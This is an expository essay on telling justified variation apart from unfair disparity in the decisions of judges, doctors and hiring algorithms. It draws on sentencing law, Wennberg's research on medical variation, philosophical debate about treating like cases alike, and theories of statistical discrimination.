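# Justified variation and unfair disparity in the decisions of judges, clinicians and algorithms

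## Two comparisons: between decision-makers and between groups

Judges set bail and sentences, doctors choose treatments, officials grant or refuse benefits, and computer programs now do some of this work. The general term for any of them is decision-maker. Two decision-makers with some discretion will decide differently, often for good reason. A patient with severe heart disease needs more hospital care than one with a sprained wrist, and few people would want a shoplifter and an armed robber to serve the same sentence. Other differences are much harder to defend, and lawyers, statisticians and health researchers have spent decades trying to tell the two kinds apart.

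People who complain about unfair differences often confuse two problems. A difference between decision-makers occurs when a defendant gets a harsher result because the case was assigned to one judge rather than another. A group disparity occurs when members of one social group get harsher results than members of another, whichever judge they face. A court can have either problem without the other, and fixing one may do nothing to fix the other.

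### The basic terms

Variation is any difference in decisions, fair or unfair. Some variation comes from allowable factors, which are features of a case that people accept as good reasons for different treatment, such as medical need or the seriousness of a crime. Decision-makers differ when the same case, or two similar ones, would end differently depending on who decides. A group disparity is the difference in treatment between social groups that remains after accounting for allowable factors. If one group of patients gets more insulin because more of its members have diabetes, the difference is variation but not a disparity.

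American writers on sentencing use the bare word "disparity" more loosely. The encyclopedia article *Sentencing* uses it for differences in treatment that need not come from prejudice, and reserves "discrimination" for differences based on illegitimate criteria such as race, gender or social class. The article also describes how a single judge may sentence equally culpable offenders inconsistently, a problem that comparisons between judges will not reveal.

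Noise is unwanted scatter in judgements of the same case, and bias is an error in one direction that decision-makers share. Suppose five doctors estimate the size of a tumour from one scan. Their estimates are noisy if they scatter around the true size, and biased if they are all a centimetre too large. In everyday English, "bias" instead means prejudice against a group. Judges who all sentence everybody too harshly share a statistical bias even though they single out no group, while one prejudiced judge among fair colleagues makes an error the others don't share. Measuring bias requires knowing the correct answer. Scatter can be measured without it, though somebody still has to decide that the scatter is unwanted.

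Decision-makers who exercise the same judgement can have different records because they receive different cases. A judge who hears mostly armed robberies will release fewer people than a judge who hears mostly shoplifting cases, and a hospital that takes the sickest patients will have a higher death rate. The make-up of the cases a decision-maker receives is called the case mix, and differences in it make any simple league table misleading.

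Random assignment is the cleanest protection. If a court clerk assigns incoming cases by lot, each judge's cases will resemble every other judge's on average, in both recorded and unrecorded features. With enough cases, a lasting difference in results must then come from the judges or from something tied to them, such as a courtroom's regular prosecutor. Many American federal courthouses assign cases this way, and *The Effect of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines on Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback, 1999) treated the practice as a "natural experiment" on judges.

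Random assignment of cases to judges helps much less with comparisons between groups, because race and sex are not randomly assigned. It ensures that one judge's Black defendants resemble another judge's Black defendants on average, but it does not ensure that Black and white defendants have similar charges and records.

### Two judges, two groups

Take a court with two judges, A and B, who decide whether to release defendants before trial. Each judge receives 100 defendants from group X and 100 from group Y, by random assignment. To keep things simple, suppose also that the two groups are alike in every allowable factor. The judges release defendants at these rates:

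| | Group X | Group Y | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| Judge B | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| Both judges | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Judges A and B each release 140 of 200 defendants. Groups X and Y also each have 140 of 200 defendants released. An audit comparing the judges and an audit comparing the groups would therefore both correctly report no difference in release rates. Yet Judge A releases 80% of defendants from group X and 60% from group Y, while Judge B releases 60% from group X and 80% from group Y. Every defendant's chance of release thus differs by 20 percentage points depending on which judge they happen to get.

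The totals look clean because opposite leanings cancel. One can write each release rate as a sum of four parts:

release rate = overall average + judge effect + group effect + interaction

The judge effect is the difference between a judge's average and the overall average, and the group effect is the same difference for a group. The interaction is what remains for a particular pairing of judge and group after adding both effects to the overall average. For Judge A, the sum is 70 + 0 + 0 + 10 = 80 with group X and 70 + 0 + 0 − 10 = 60 with group Y. All the unfairness is in the interaction, which each auditor removed by averaging.

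Real judges have shown this pattern in hypothetical cases, across types of crime rather than social groups. In 1974, before federal sentencing had guidelines, Eldridge and Partridge sent federal judges identical reports on hypothetical offenders and asked what sentences they would impose. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Presentencing, Inter-Judge, and Regional Disparity* recounts that some judges were fairly lenient with drug traffickers and harder on white-collar offenders, while others did the reverse. Two judges with these opposite tendencies could look the same in a comparison of average severity.

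Now change the figures, so that both judges lean the same way and one is stricter than the other:

| | Group X | Group Y | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| Judge B | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Both judges | 70% | 50% | 60% |

The interaction is now zero. The figure for Judge B with group Y is 60 − 10 − 10 + 0 = 40, so a defendant from group Y who draws Judge B is disadvantaged both by the judge and by group membership. Both auditors will find a difference this time.

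Suppose a reformer then persuades the judges to decide identically. If B adopts A's habits, both release 80% of group X and 60% of group Y. If A adopts B's, the rates are 60% and 40%, and if they meet in the middle, 70% and 50%. Each change removes the difference between the judges but leaves the twenty-point gap between the groups. Giving all the cases to one computer program would also remove the differences between decision-makers, but the program may still treat the groups unequally. Conversely, if each judge applies his or her own average rate to everybody, A releases 70% of both groups and B 50%. This closes the gap between the groups, but which judge hears a case matters as much as before.

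Two judges with equal release rates can still disagree about many defendants. If each would release 70 of the same 100 defendants, they could choose entirely different people to detain. They would then differ on 60 cases, and their agreement, meaning the share of cases in which both would reach the same result, would be only 40%. Agreement could also be 100%, if both would detain the same 30 people, so release rates alone cannot show how often the judges agree.

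### Frankel and the sentencing of criminals

Much of the modern concern with differences between judges goes back to Marvin Frankel, who became a federal trial judge in New York in 1965. Within a week or two he had to sentence someone, and realised that nothing in law school had prepared him for it and that almost none of his colleagues knew more. For bank robbery, a judge could choose any sentence from 0 to 25 years. Frankel (1986) recalled soon discovering that the sentence depended less on the crime or the criminal than on the judge's views and predilections, which he called "the antithesis of a system of law". He thought judges had firmer rules for setting damages for a bent fender than for sending someone to prison.

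Frankel's short book *Criminal Sentences: Law Without Order* came out in 1973. In a passage that Wright (1999) reproduces in *Rules for Sentencing Revolutions*, Frankel condemns the "almost wholly unchecked and sweeping powers" of sentencing judges as "terrifying and intolerable" in a society devoted to the rule of law. Time magazine quoted another phrase, about the power of sentencers "to be arbitrary and discriminatory". Those two adjectives fit the two comparisons fairly well, since a sentence is arbitrary if it depends on which judge happens to hear the case and discriminatory if it depends on the defendant's group. Frankel's own 1986 account is mostly about arbitrariness.

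His remedy was a commission that would write guidelines for judges without fixing one sentence for each crime. Defendants' personal circumstances would still count, but the guidelines would set their weights so that these no longer varied with a judge's tastes. Judges who agree on which factors are allowable may still reach different sentences, because one gives a prior conviction twice the weight that another does. Hofer and colleagues note that most statistical studies of sentencing do not test for such differences in weight.

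Congress took up the idea in the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984, which set up the U.S. Sentencing Commission. The bill's Senate sponsors included Edward Kennedy and Strom Thurmond, who disagreed on most other issues. According to Wright, liberals associated the word "disparity" with judges who discriminated by race, class and gender, while conservatives associated it with judges who were too lenient.

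The wording remains in Title 28 of the U.S. Code, *Judiciary and Judicial Procedure*. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's purposes include "avoiding unwarranted sentencing disparities among defendants with similar records" and similar criminal conduct, while keeping "sufficient flexibility to permit individualized sentences" where a case has mitigating or aggravating features not covered by the general rules. A parallel provision of the Code requires sentencing judges to consider unwarranted disparities too. The Commission must also keep its guidelines "entirely neutral" as to race, sex, national origin, creed and socioeconomic status. Congress therefore wrote both comparisons into the law, though two similar defendants of different races would fall under either provision. The guidelines took effect in 1987 and, according to Hofer and colleagues, modestly narrowed the differences between judges.

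### Wennberg and the geography of medicine

Wennberg (2011), in *Time to tackle unwarranted variations in practice*, traces the study of variation in medicine to Alison Glover, who showed in 1938 that the tonsillectomy rate among British schoolchildren differed from place to place. John Wennberg began his own work in Vermont. The method, small-area analysis, is to count the operations, hospital stays and spending of the people who live in each small area, divide by the population, and compare neighbouring areas.

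*Small Area Variations in Health Care Delivery* (Wennberg and Gittelsohn, 1973) reported wide variation between neighbouring communities in Vermont in resources, use of services and spending. Residents' needs did not seem to account for it. Vermont was rural and its population fairly uniform. The researchers had expected to find that people everywhere were getting too little care, according to a history of *The Dartmouth Atlas of Health Care*, the project that grew out of this work.

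Wennberg later gave the finding a definition. Variation is unwarranted, according to Wennberg (2002), in *Unwarranted variations in healthcare delivery*, when neither the type or severity of illness nor the preferences of patients can explain it. He sorted care into three categories, because the causes and the remedies differ:

- **Effective care** has proven benefits and no serious trade-offs. Beta blockers after a heart attack are an example. Practically every eligible patient should get them, so a low rate means underuse. Among regions with highly ranked heart hospitals, the best gave them to 83% of ideal candidates and the worst to under 40%.
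- **Preference-sensitive care** involves a choice between acceptable options, such as removing a lump or the whole breast in early breast cancer. The right rate is whatever well-informed patients would choose, and nobody can read it off a chart. In practice, Wennberg argued, the doctor's opinion tends to win.
- **Supply-sensitive care** means visits, tests and hospital stays, mostly for chronic illness. Medical theory gives almost no guidance on how often patients need them, and local capacity fills the gap. Doctors tend to fill their appointment books, so a region with twice as many cardiologists for its population will see patients about twice as often.

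One of Wennberg's comparisons resembles that of the two judges, with similar totals hiding opposite habits. Boston and New Haven had well-matched populations and nearly the same overall rate of surgery. But New Haven residents were more than twice as likely to have a coronary bypass, while Bostonians were twice as likely to have surgery on the carotid artery in the neck.

The decision-makers in this research are whole medical communities, and social groups appear almost only as variables to hold constant. When Wennberg compared regions by their spending per person under Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, he adjusted for age, sex, race, illness and price, and still found that spending varied more than twofold. Adjusting for race makes sense there because a region's racial make-up is part of its case mix, but in a study of racial disparity the same adjustment would remove the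 disparity being studied.

*The Role of Electronic Medical Records in Reducing Unwarranted Clinical Variation* quotes a maxim that medicine should "hold on to variation across patients" and limit variation across clinicians. This is sound advice about differences between decision-makers. But a gap between two groups of patients is also variation across patients, and the maxim offers no way to distinguish it from the variation that good individual care produces.

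### What "unwarranted" adds

Both traditions depend on the word "unwarranted." According to O'Hear (2006), in *The Duty to Avoid Disparity*, the Senate committee that shaped the sentencing law called it the key word and said it did not want to abolish justifiable differences. O'Hear divides the judge's task into two steps. The judge first finds out what sentences others have received for the same crime, which is a matter of fact; the national average for bank robbery, for example, was once eleven years. The judge must then decide whether this robber should get a different sentence, which cannot be settled by looking at an average. O'Hear mentions a robber who wore a pink wig. The wig makes the case unusual but is no reason for a longer sentence, whereas most people would say a loaded gun is. Distinguishing between the two requires a view about what punishment is for.

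People who hold different views will therefore find different amounts of unfairness in the same records. Hofer and colleagues give the example of an offender who looks after young children. Many people think this is a good reason to avoid prison, but it has no clear link to the purposes of sentencing listed in the statute, and a childless offender guilty of the same crime might well object. If judges do spare such parents prison, and most of those parents are mothers, a researcher who counts childcare as an allowable factor will report a smaller gap between men and women than one who does not.

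Kate Stith and José Cabranes, critics of the guidelines whose book Wright reviews, challenged the whole idea of measuring unwarranted disparity. They argued that a fact that matters to a judge who wants to deter others may be irrelevant to a judge who wants to keep a dangerous person off the streets, so nobody can say which cases are alike before settling what the sentence is meant to achieve. The logic seems right, but it does not show that a defendant should have to accept whichever purpose the assigned judge favours.

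Wennberg's definition, which looks more factual, counts as unwarranted any variation that illness and patient preference do not explain. *Understanding regional variation in euthanasia using geomedical frameworks* objects that Wennberg does not elaborate this residual category. Choosing which explanations make variation warranted is itself a moral position, and *Audit and feedback to reduce unwarranted clinical variation at scale* says that calling variation unwarranted is "a value judgement". Several countries now publish atlases of clinical variation, which mostly show how often people in each area have a given procedure. *From data to practice change* observes that the atlases rarely examine whether patients' needs explain the differences, and leave readers to decide how much of the variation is unwarranted.

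## When may two decision-makers treat like cases differently?

Anyone who calls a difference between two judges' decisions unwarranted is relying on the maxim that like cases should be treated alike, which is often credited to Aristotle. Few people dispute this maxim, but philosophers disagree about whether it means anything on its own and whether a judge who breaks it thereby wrongs anyone.

### Which cases are alike?

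The maxim that like cases should be treated alike needs a standard of likeness, because no two cases are alike in every respect. Peter Westen, an American legal scholar, argued in *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982) that this standard alone determines how a case should be treated. Peters (1996), in *Foolish Consistency*, explains the objection with an imaginary law that admits people to legal practice if and only if they pass the bar exam. X and Y have both passed. They differ in height, age and taste in clothes, but these differences are irrelevant because admission depends only on the exam. Calling X and Y alike therefore means that both are entitled to practise. The maxim then amounts to "people entitled to the same treatment are entitled to the same treatment", which is true but gives no guidance. An official who knows the exam rule can decide Y's case without considering X's.

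Peters suspects that defenders of the maxim really believe something stronger, that the treatment X got is itself a reason to give Y the same. Suppose X fails the exam but gets in through a clerical error, and Y then fails with the same score. The exam rule keeps Y out, but on the stronger version X's admission gives Y at least some argument for getting in too. This is a substantive claim, and Peters rejects it.

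The philosopher Frej Klem Thomsen, in *Concept, Principle, and Norm*, tries to state the stronger version exactly. Imagine a court that gives people with some property P prison terms 25% longer than it gives everyone else. If P is premeditation, the court may be acting quite properly. If P is having the wrong parents, it is not. A court that gives everyone the same term can go wrong too, by ignoring premeditation. Thomsen therefore defines like cases and like treatment separately:

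- Two cases are alike if the same decisions would be permissible in both, leaving aside how the court has dealt with anybody else.
- A court treats two cases alike if it does the same thing in both, and doing so doesn't require it to distinguish them by a property they don't share.

The principle is that a court has some reason to decide a case the way it has most often decided like cases, just because it has decided them that way. This reason gets stronger as the share of like cases decided that way rises, but other reasons may outweigh it.

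Oddly, this definition makes a burglary and a fraud like cases if the permissible sentences for each are exactly two to three years in prison. Part of Westen's objection also still holds, since nobody can identify like cases from the files without first deciding which sentences would be permissible. But the principle is no longer empty, because it gives the court a reason to consider a past mistake that the court would ignore under the exam rule alone.

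### A deserved sentence and a lighter one

Suppose two burglars each deserve three years in prison, but one judge gives the first burglar three years and another judge gives the second only one. Philosophers still analyze such cases using a distinction Joel Feinberg drew in a 1974 article. Noncomparative justice concerns what a person is due regardless of what others get, while comparative justice concerns how one person's treatment compares with another's. The first burglar got the sentence he deserved, so his only possible complaint is comparative. Feinberg thought noncomparative injustice tended to be more serious.

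Peters argues that consistency has no value beyond its effects. In his example, a sexist judge lets a bad legal claim go forward because he finds the plaintiff attractive, and another judge then correctly dismisses an identical claim from a second plaintiff. Many people will feel that the second plaintiff was treated unfairly. Peters thinks the injustice lies in the favour done to the first plaintiff, and that observers attach their unease to the second because he came off worse. Visible inconsistency may also do real harm by damaging confidence in the courts and making it harder for people to plan, but Peters's view allows for this because these harms are effects of the difference in treatment. He adds that a court that repeated the earlier mistake would treat the second plaintiff differently from every litigant who ever received justice, and would make his rights depend on whose case came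 first.

Thomsen reaches the same verdict by a different argument. He points out that moral reasons often conflict, so a conflict between equality and justice doesn't make equality incoherent. His own objection is based on an imagined court that treats everyone equally unjustly, until it accidentally decides one case justly. Nobody notices, and nobody is better or worse off as a result. Thomsen thinks the court had no reason at all to treat that case as badly as the rest, so he concludes that the principle is false.

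The legal philosopher Alfonso Ruiz Miguel had offered an apparent counterexample, in which an official seems to wrong a man while following the rule. An office is supposed to issue certificates the next day but in practice issues them in five minutes. When a man argues with the official, the official tells him to come back tomorrow. Thomsen agrees that something is wrong and attributes it to the official's malice, the humiliation, and the fact that the man ends up below everyone else.

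Those explanations are plausible, but the court example is so simplified that it leaves out most of what a real prisoner complains about. A burglar serving three years beside a cellmate who got one for the same crime knows about the difference and loses two years because of it. Thomsen reports that one reviewer had the opposite intuition about the example, and admits that argument can't go much further when such intuitions clash. He also keeps the maxim as a working habit for courts, because it saves deliberation and because a judge who follows many earlier decisions is pooling the views of many fallible people, whose combined view will often be more accurate than the judge's own.

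If three years is the right sentence, the case against the first burglar's complaint is strong, because cutting his term would add a second mistake to the first. But this argument relies on somebody knowing that three years is right.

### Unlucky in one's judge

In *Lucky in Your Judge*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2008) is less interested in bad luck caused by incompetent judges than in the bad luck people can have when all the judges know the law and reason with care. He begins with the more obvious kind, using the part-time justices of small towns in New York State, who need no legal training. One of them, a telephone repairman, told a reporter that he followed his own common sense, "And the hell with the law." Another dismissed a man's claim for $1,588.60 after privately interviewing the other side's witness.

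He distinguishes three complaints. The first is unpredictability, since people can't plan their lives if they can't tell which standard a court will apply. The second is arbitrariness, since people should face prison or financial ruin only for a good reason, and being assigned a particular judge isn't one. The third is unfairness, which arises when the outcomes of different cases don't stand in the right relation to each other, for example when a lesser crime gets a longer sentence.

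Careful judges can answer some of these complaints. Each gives proper reasons, so neither decision is arbitrary by itself. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin told Waldron that people suffer unpredictably at the hands of government all the time, for instance when it closes a naval base, and have no special grievance. Waldron isn't sure about that reply. He uses the example of a forger and a robber to show that the complaint of unfairness remains. The table gives the sentence that each of two judges would impose on them.

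| | Forger | Robber |
|---|---|---|
| First judge | 15 years | 30 years |
| Second judge | 5 years | 10 years |

Both judges think the robbery is twice as grave as the forgery. The second judge keeps both sentences low to leave room for longer ones for rape and murder, while the first sees less need for fine distinctions at the top of the scale. If the first judge sentences the forger and the second sentences the robber, the forger gets fifteen years and the robber ten, though both judges consider the robbery worse. If the court assigns each case by a separate coin toss, this happens to one such pair in four. Telling the judges to be more consistent won't help, because each already applies their own scale consistently.

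Waldron reports that Chaim Gans, commenting on the paper, replied that unlike treatment gives a person a moral complaint only if that person's own treatment is unjust. On this view, if fifteen years is too long for forgery, the forger has a complaint whatever sentence the robber received. If fifteen years is not too long, the robber's lenient sentence gives the forger no complaint.

Waldron finds this plausible, but suspects that some of its appeal comes from an unstated assumption that everybody knows what justice requires. The two judges disagree about what it requires without being stupid or acting in bad faith, and so do the citizens they sentence. Where people disagree about justice, he argues, treating like cases alike may matter whatever one thinks of the sentences. He adds that the state asks the forger to submit to a burden partly on the ground that others bear the same one, and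 in this case they don't.

Gans could answer that disagreement makes it harder to know whether the forger's sentence is unjust, but doesn't change whether it is. Two very different sentences for the same crime would then be evidence that at least one is wrong, though the difference would not itself be the injustice. Waldron's point about the burdens that citizens share seems harder to answer, since a state that can't tell which of two scales is correct can still avoid using both at once. Both views give reason to look for differences between conscientious judges, and the dispute matters more for deciding what to do about them. If Gans is right, persuading two judges to agree on the same unjust sentence achieves nothing for the person who receives it, whereas on Waldron's view it achieves something, though perhaps not much.

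Waldron doesn't think the problem has a clean solution. A legislature could remove judgement altogether with a rule that every judge would apply the same way, such as capping punitive damages at ten times the compensation. But such a rule would be very crude, and judges would have to interpret a subtler one, which would bring back the differences between them. He ends by advising readers to take the complaint seriously and admit that there may be little to do about it.

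### When several answers are acceptable

The burglars' case assumed a single correct sentence, but the criminologist Norval Morris held that desert only rules out sentences that are plainly too harsh or too lenient. Marmor (2004) discusses such a case in *Should Like Cases Be Treated Alike?* Any term from 8 to 12 years would suit a particular armed robbery, and a judge has imposed 10. A second judge is considering 12 for a robbery that is identical in every relevant way.

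Neither sentence would be a mistake, so the difference between them isn't evidence of error. The usual reasons can't settle the matter either, because by assumption they don't favor any particular sentence between 8 and 12 years. Marmor thinks this makes the case the most interesting test of whether consistency matters in itself. On Gans's principle, the second robber has no complaint, even though he will spend two more years in prison than the first and nobody can give him a reason for the difference.

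Marmor considers two reasons for matching the earlier sentence and finds neither strong:

- **Appearance.** A robber who gets the same term as others has less cause to suspect prejudice. But a prejudiced judge can nearly always find something to distinguish one case from the next, and Marmor expects published reasons and appeals to work better.
- **Predictability.** Taxpayers should be able to work out in advance what a transaction will cost them. Robbers have no similar claim to know the price of a robbery.

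Marmor also gives reasons for letting courts differ. When judges must choose between values that no common scale can rank, such as economic efficiency and environmental protection, different rulings let people see over time what each choice leads to. Different rulings can also suit populations that want different things. He ends by acknowledging that he has no general answer.

The argument from experiment fits regulation much better than prison terms. Marmor himself notes that an experiment is pointless unless somebody monitors the results, and two judges who happen to prefer 10 and 12 years are not conducting an experiment. The argument from diversity supports differences between regions, but hardly between neighbouring courtrooms. There is therefore little reason for the extra two years. Marmor also seems to underrate the fact that if 10 years fits the crime as well as 12, the second judge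 can choose 10 without making the sentence less just. Even a weak reason for consistency should be enough when there is no reason against it.

Thomsen considers a version of the principle limited to permissible decisions, and objects that it gives too much weight to chance. If another judge had imposed 12 years first, the principle would now favour 12. This is a good objection to treating the first sentence imposed as specially correct, but it is less clear that it rules out settling on some figure and keeping to it.

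In medicine, two treatments can both fall within the acceptable range when the expert community honestly disagrees about which is better. Research ethicists call this clinical equipoise. If two surgeons then treat similar patients differently, and tell them about the alternative, neither patient has lost anything they had a claim to. Marmor's argument from experiment is also strongest here, because a randomised trial can show which treatment is better. Once good evidence favours one treatment, a surgeon who keeps using the other needs a different justification.

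Patient preference also justifies differences in treatment. Two women with the same early breast cancer may want different operations, and by Thomsen's definition their cases are then not alike, since the permissible treatment differs. If the patients' preferences explain the difference, exchanging their surgeons should not change either woman's operation. Treatments that change with the surgeon reflect the surgeons' preferences instead, which Wennberg argued is often the case.

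Bruers (2023), in *Unwanted Arbitrariness*, proposes a rule for choices that nobody can fully justify. A person who can't avoid making such a choice must tolerate other people choosing differently. The rule suits two doctors, or two patients, who choose different treatments when neither is known to be better. It suits sentencing less well, because defendants have to live with the judges' choices.

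### Open lotteries and hidden ones

Courts often assign cases to judges by lot. Mautner (2008), in *Luck in the Courts*, observes that once the law leaves room for more than one answer, litigants are in effect playing a lottery "in which judges are the prizes". Suppose 60% of a court's judges would acquit John and 40% would convict him. With one randomly chosen judge John has a 60% chance of acquittal, although a vote of the whole bench would certainly acquit him. Larger panels reduce the luck. With three judges deciding by majority, the chance of acquittal is:

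0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648, or about 65%

Five judges raise John's chance of acquittal to 68%. Mautner notes that Maimonides, the medieval Jewish jurist, required 23 judges for a capital case. With that many, a simple majority vote would acquit John about 84% of the time. Adding judges is costly, so Mautner would reserve it for cases with grave consequences. It also assumes that the majority view among judges is the proper benchmark, so it reduces the role of luck without necessarily making the verdict correct.

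Many people regard lotteries as a model of fairness. If two patients have equal claims to the only available donor kidney, drawing lots seems better than letting a doctor pick a favourite. It is therefore puzzling that anyone should have a grievance when courts assign judges by lot.

Differences caused by chance are harder to justify when the role of chance is hidden. A patient who loses an open lottery for a kidney knows that the result was not a judgment of him. A convicted robber is told that his crime deserves 12 years, even though another judge would have named a different sentence. People with inside knowledge also benefit from this secrecy. Waldron quotes an old account of a Chicago defence lawyer and a prosecutor who went through a list of 28 judges to agree on one for a series of trials, with the defence lawyer rejecting many of them for their temperament or politics. Courts assign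 judges at random partly to prevent this kind of bargaining, which is a good reason to do so.

Openness alone does not make different treatment fair, however. Suppose a court published every judge's sentencing record and drew the judges' names in public, so that all defendants faced the same known odds. Waldron denies that such a pure judicial lottery would be fair in the sense that matters, because giving defendants equal odds does not amount to treating them equally. His own figures support this. Before the draw, the forger can expect an average of 10 years and the robber 20, which is the ratio both judges think right, but after the draw the forger serves longer than the robber in one pair out of four.

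The more important difference between the kidney and the prison term is scarcity. Two patients can't share one kidney, so only their chances of receiving it can be made equal. A court can give two robbers the same sentence, because one robber's sentence doesn't use up the other's. When equal results are possible, a lottery needs another justification. A randomised medical trial has one, since it produces knowledge that may help later patients, and the participants agree to take part while nobody knows which treatment is better. Assigning judges at random is justified because it prevents anyone from choosing the judge, but that doesn't justify leaving large differences between the sentences that judges give in like cases.

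### Markel, Hessick and the coin toss

Dan Markel, an American law professor, argued in *Luck or Law*, a manuscript unpublished at his death, that indeterminate sentencing may violate the US Constitution. He meant systems in which judges or parole officials have a wide range of outcomes and hardly any standards for choosing among them, need not give detailed reasons, and face no meaningful review. In *Equality and Justice*, Carissa Byrne Hessick sets out his argument and disagrees with much of it.

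Markel distinguished discriminatory decisions, such as those based on race, from arbitrary ones, such as those based on a defendant's name, and from random ones, which are effectively coin tosses. He argued that courts would never let a roulette wheel decide guilt and shouldn't accept similar luck in punishment. His preferred remedy was binding guidelines. He had earlier argued against mercy, saying that sparing some offenders and not others for reasons unrelated to the crime violates equal liberty under law.

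Hessick replies that a judge who has discretion must still exercise judgement, and that one who decided sentences by flipping coins would be abusing that discretion. The whole system is not arbitrary just because some judges may decide arbitrarily. Criminal law already lets people's liberty depend on standards such as "reasonable", which different juries may apply differently.

Hessick worries mainly that sentencing guidelines sacrifice proportionality, the fit between the punishment and the particular crime. Rule-makers must decide in advance which facts will count, and they always leave some out. Stephen Breyer, a principal drafter of the federal guidelines, conceded that the number of possibly relevant distinctions is endless. A speed limit of 65 miles an hour, similarly, doesn't account for ice on the road. Hessick concludes that anyone who thinks punishment should match what the offender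 deserves, as Markel did, should put proportionality before uniformity.

This is a fair warning about detailed rules, but it assumes that discretion delivers proportionality, and Waldron's two judges show how it can fail to. Each judge's sentences are proportionate within that judge's own courtroom, yet the forger sentenced in one serves longer than the robber sentenced in the other. Some loss of uniformity does let decisions fit the facts better, but the scatter that Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe in *Noise* doesn't, because it is unrelated to the facts of the case. Removing that scatter would not reduce proportionality, if one could do it without also removing the variation that responds to real differences.

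Hessick offers a compromise that may do some of this. She agrees with Markel that American systems went wrong by not requiring judges to explain sentences and not letting higher courts review them. In Australia, New Zealand and Ireland, judges have kept wide discretion, but appeal courts have developed law on which factors count, and sometimes suggest ranges. By her account, sentences there still vary with the judge, but less than they otherwise would. Nobody has to foresee every relevant fact under this approach, but there must be enough appeals, and appeal judges must agree with one another more than trial judges do.

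### One arbitrary decision and many

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argue that in hiring and lending, where the law gives no detailed criteria for choosing, a single arbitrary decision usually wrongs no one. A manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is foolish, but it is hard to say what duty to the applicants the manager has broken.

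Creel and Hellman consider three things an applicant might mean by calling an employer's decision arbitrary. The first is that it was unpredictable. Applicants have no general right to predictability, though an employer who advertises one set of criteria and applies another may owe something to people who relied on the advertisement. The second is that it followed no rule, which is rarely true of an algorithm, since algorithms follow rules by nature. The third is that the employer's method serves the employer's own aims badly, given the available evidence. This complaint assumes that the employer owes the applicant a duty to be good at pursuing the employer's own interests, which Creel and Hellman find very odd. They treat the appeal to like cases in the same way. If a company wants the best widget makers and its algorithm accepts one good candidate but rejects an equally good one, the algorithm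 is less good than it might be, and the loss is mainly the company's. Refusing someone because of race does wrong the applicant, but not because it is arbitrary, since statistically it may even serve the employer's aims.

When many employers use the same hiring method, its mistakes can shut some qualified applicants out of every job they apply for. Suppose a hiring program wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants, and each of them applies to ten firms. If the firms' programs make their mistakes independently, a qualified applicant can expect one wrongful rejection on average, and has a one in ten billion chance of being rejected by all ten. If all ten firms use the same program on the same application, the average is still one, but all ten firms reject one qualified applicant in ten. Rival programs can have a similar effect if their makers trained them on the same data, because they may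 pick up the same accidental patterns. For example, if the shared data include a few bad employees from one college, the programs could count that against every later graduate of the college.

Creel and Hellman object to the breadth of the exclusion. Being shut out of most jobs or loans limits a person's life so severely that it needs a justification. A method that doesn't serve the firms' own aims can't justify it, and even one that does may not be enough. They propose putting some variation back. Imagine 1,000 applicants, ten of them qualified. Two programs each find nine of the ten, but one misses Juan and the other misses Alice. Each program is right about 999 people, so a firm has no reason of its own to prefer either. If firms choose at random between the two programs for each decision, neither Alice nor Juan is shut out everywhere, and the firms lose nothing.

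This reverses the lesson of the sentencing examples, where agreement between judges protected defendants. The reason seems to be the number of chances each person gets. A job applicant can apply to many employers and needs only one to say yes, so differences between employers help protect him from being rejected everywhere. A defendant gets one judge, apart from any appeal, so he can't benefit from another judge's leniency.

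Creel and Hellman make an exception for criminal justice, where so much is at stake for the individual that decision-makers have a duty to be accurate. An isolated arbitrary decision can be wrong there because it breaches that duty. They don't discuss whether medicine should be treated like criminal justice or like hiring.

The treatment of individual patients probably belongs with criminal justice rather than hiring. The argument about hiring depends on employers having no duty to act in the applicant's interest. Doctors must act in the patient's interest, so a doctor who ignores good evidence and picks a treatment on a whim has failed the patient, even if every other doctor in the country would have done better. Creel and Hellman would presumably say that the wrong lies in the broken duty, not in the arbitrariness, but the patient has a complaint either way. But a doctor choosing between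 treatments in equipoise breaks no duty of accuracy, and neither does a hospital that draws lots between patients with equal claims to one bed.

Repetition also does harm in medicine, though less uniformly than in hiring. A patient with time and money can seek a second opinion, but it helps little if both doctors rely on programs with the same blind spot. This is a realistic worry, since Creel and Hellman cite a finding that medical deep-learning studies in the United States drew their patients disproportionately from California, Massachusetts and New York. An emergency patient can't seek a second opinion and is closer to the defendant's position. Choosing one of several equally good programs at random would spread the errors around, but it wouldn't make that patient's diagnosis any more accurate. Using the majority result from all the programs might, for the same reason that John does better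 with a panel than with a single judge, provided that each program is right more often than not and they don't all make the same mistakes.

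## When is a difference between groups discrimination? Moral theories and legal tests

A defendant whose group is detained more often has a different complaint from one who happens to draw a severe judge, because the group's higher detention rate may have nothing to do with luck. Creel and Hellman held that an employer who rejects someone because of race wrongs that person even when race has predictive value. Philosophers disagree about what the wrong is, and the courts' legal tests don't quite match any of the philosophers' answers.

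### A judge who uses an accurate average

Suppose that, among defendants with the same charge and criminal record, 20% of those from group X fail to return to court if released, compared with 10% of those from group Y. A judge detains anyone whose risk is above 15%, so she detains the members of X and releases the members of Y. This is statistical discrimination, which means treating people according to their group's average because the average helps predict their behavior. The judge's figures are correct and she has no hostility toward members of X, but 80 of every 100 she detains would have returned to court.

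Deborah Hellman argued in *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008) that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people, which means treating them as lesser human beings while having the power or standing to put them down. Whether an act demeans depends on its social meaning, so it can demean even if the motive is kind and the victim doesn't feel insulted. A school principal who seats pupils by surname does nothing wrong, but one who sends Black pupils to one side of the hall and white pupils to the other demeans the Black pupils, even if the seats are equally good. Similarly, whether the bail judge demeans the members of X depends on who they are, regardless of whether the 20% figure is accurate. She does if they are a racial minority that officials have long treated as dangerous, but probably doesn't if they are people under 25.

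Benjamin Eidelson, in *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015), looks instead at how the judge deliberates. On his account, respecting people as individuals means giving reasonable weight to the available evidence of how they have chosen to live, and not belittling their capacity to choose differently in future. If a member of X has kept twelve earlier court dates and the judge doesn't bother to find out, she has failed to treat him as an individual. If she reads the file, gives that record reasonable weight and also gives some weight to his group membership, Eidelson's objection may no longer apply.

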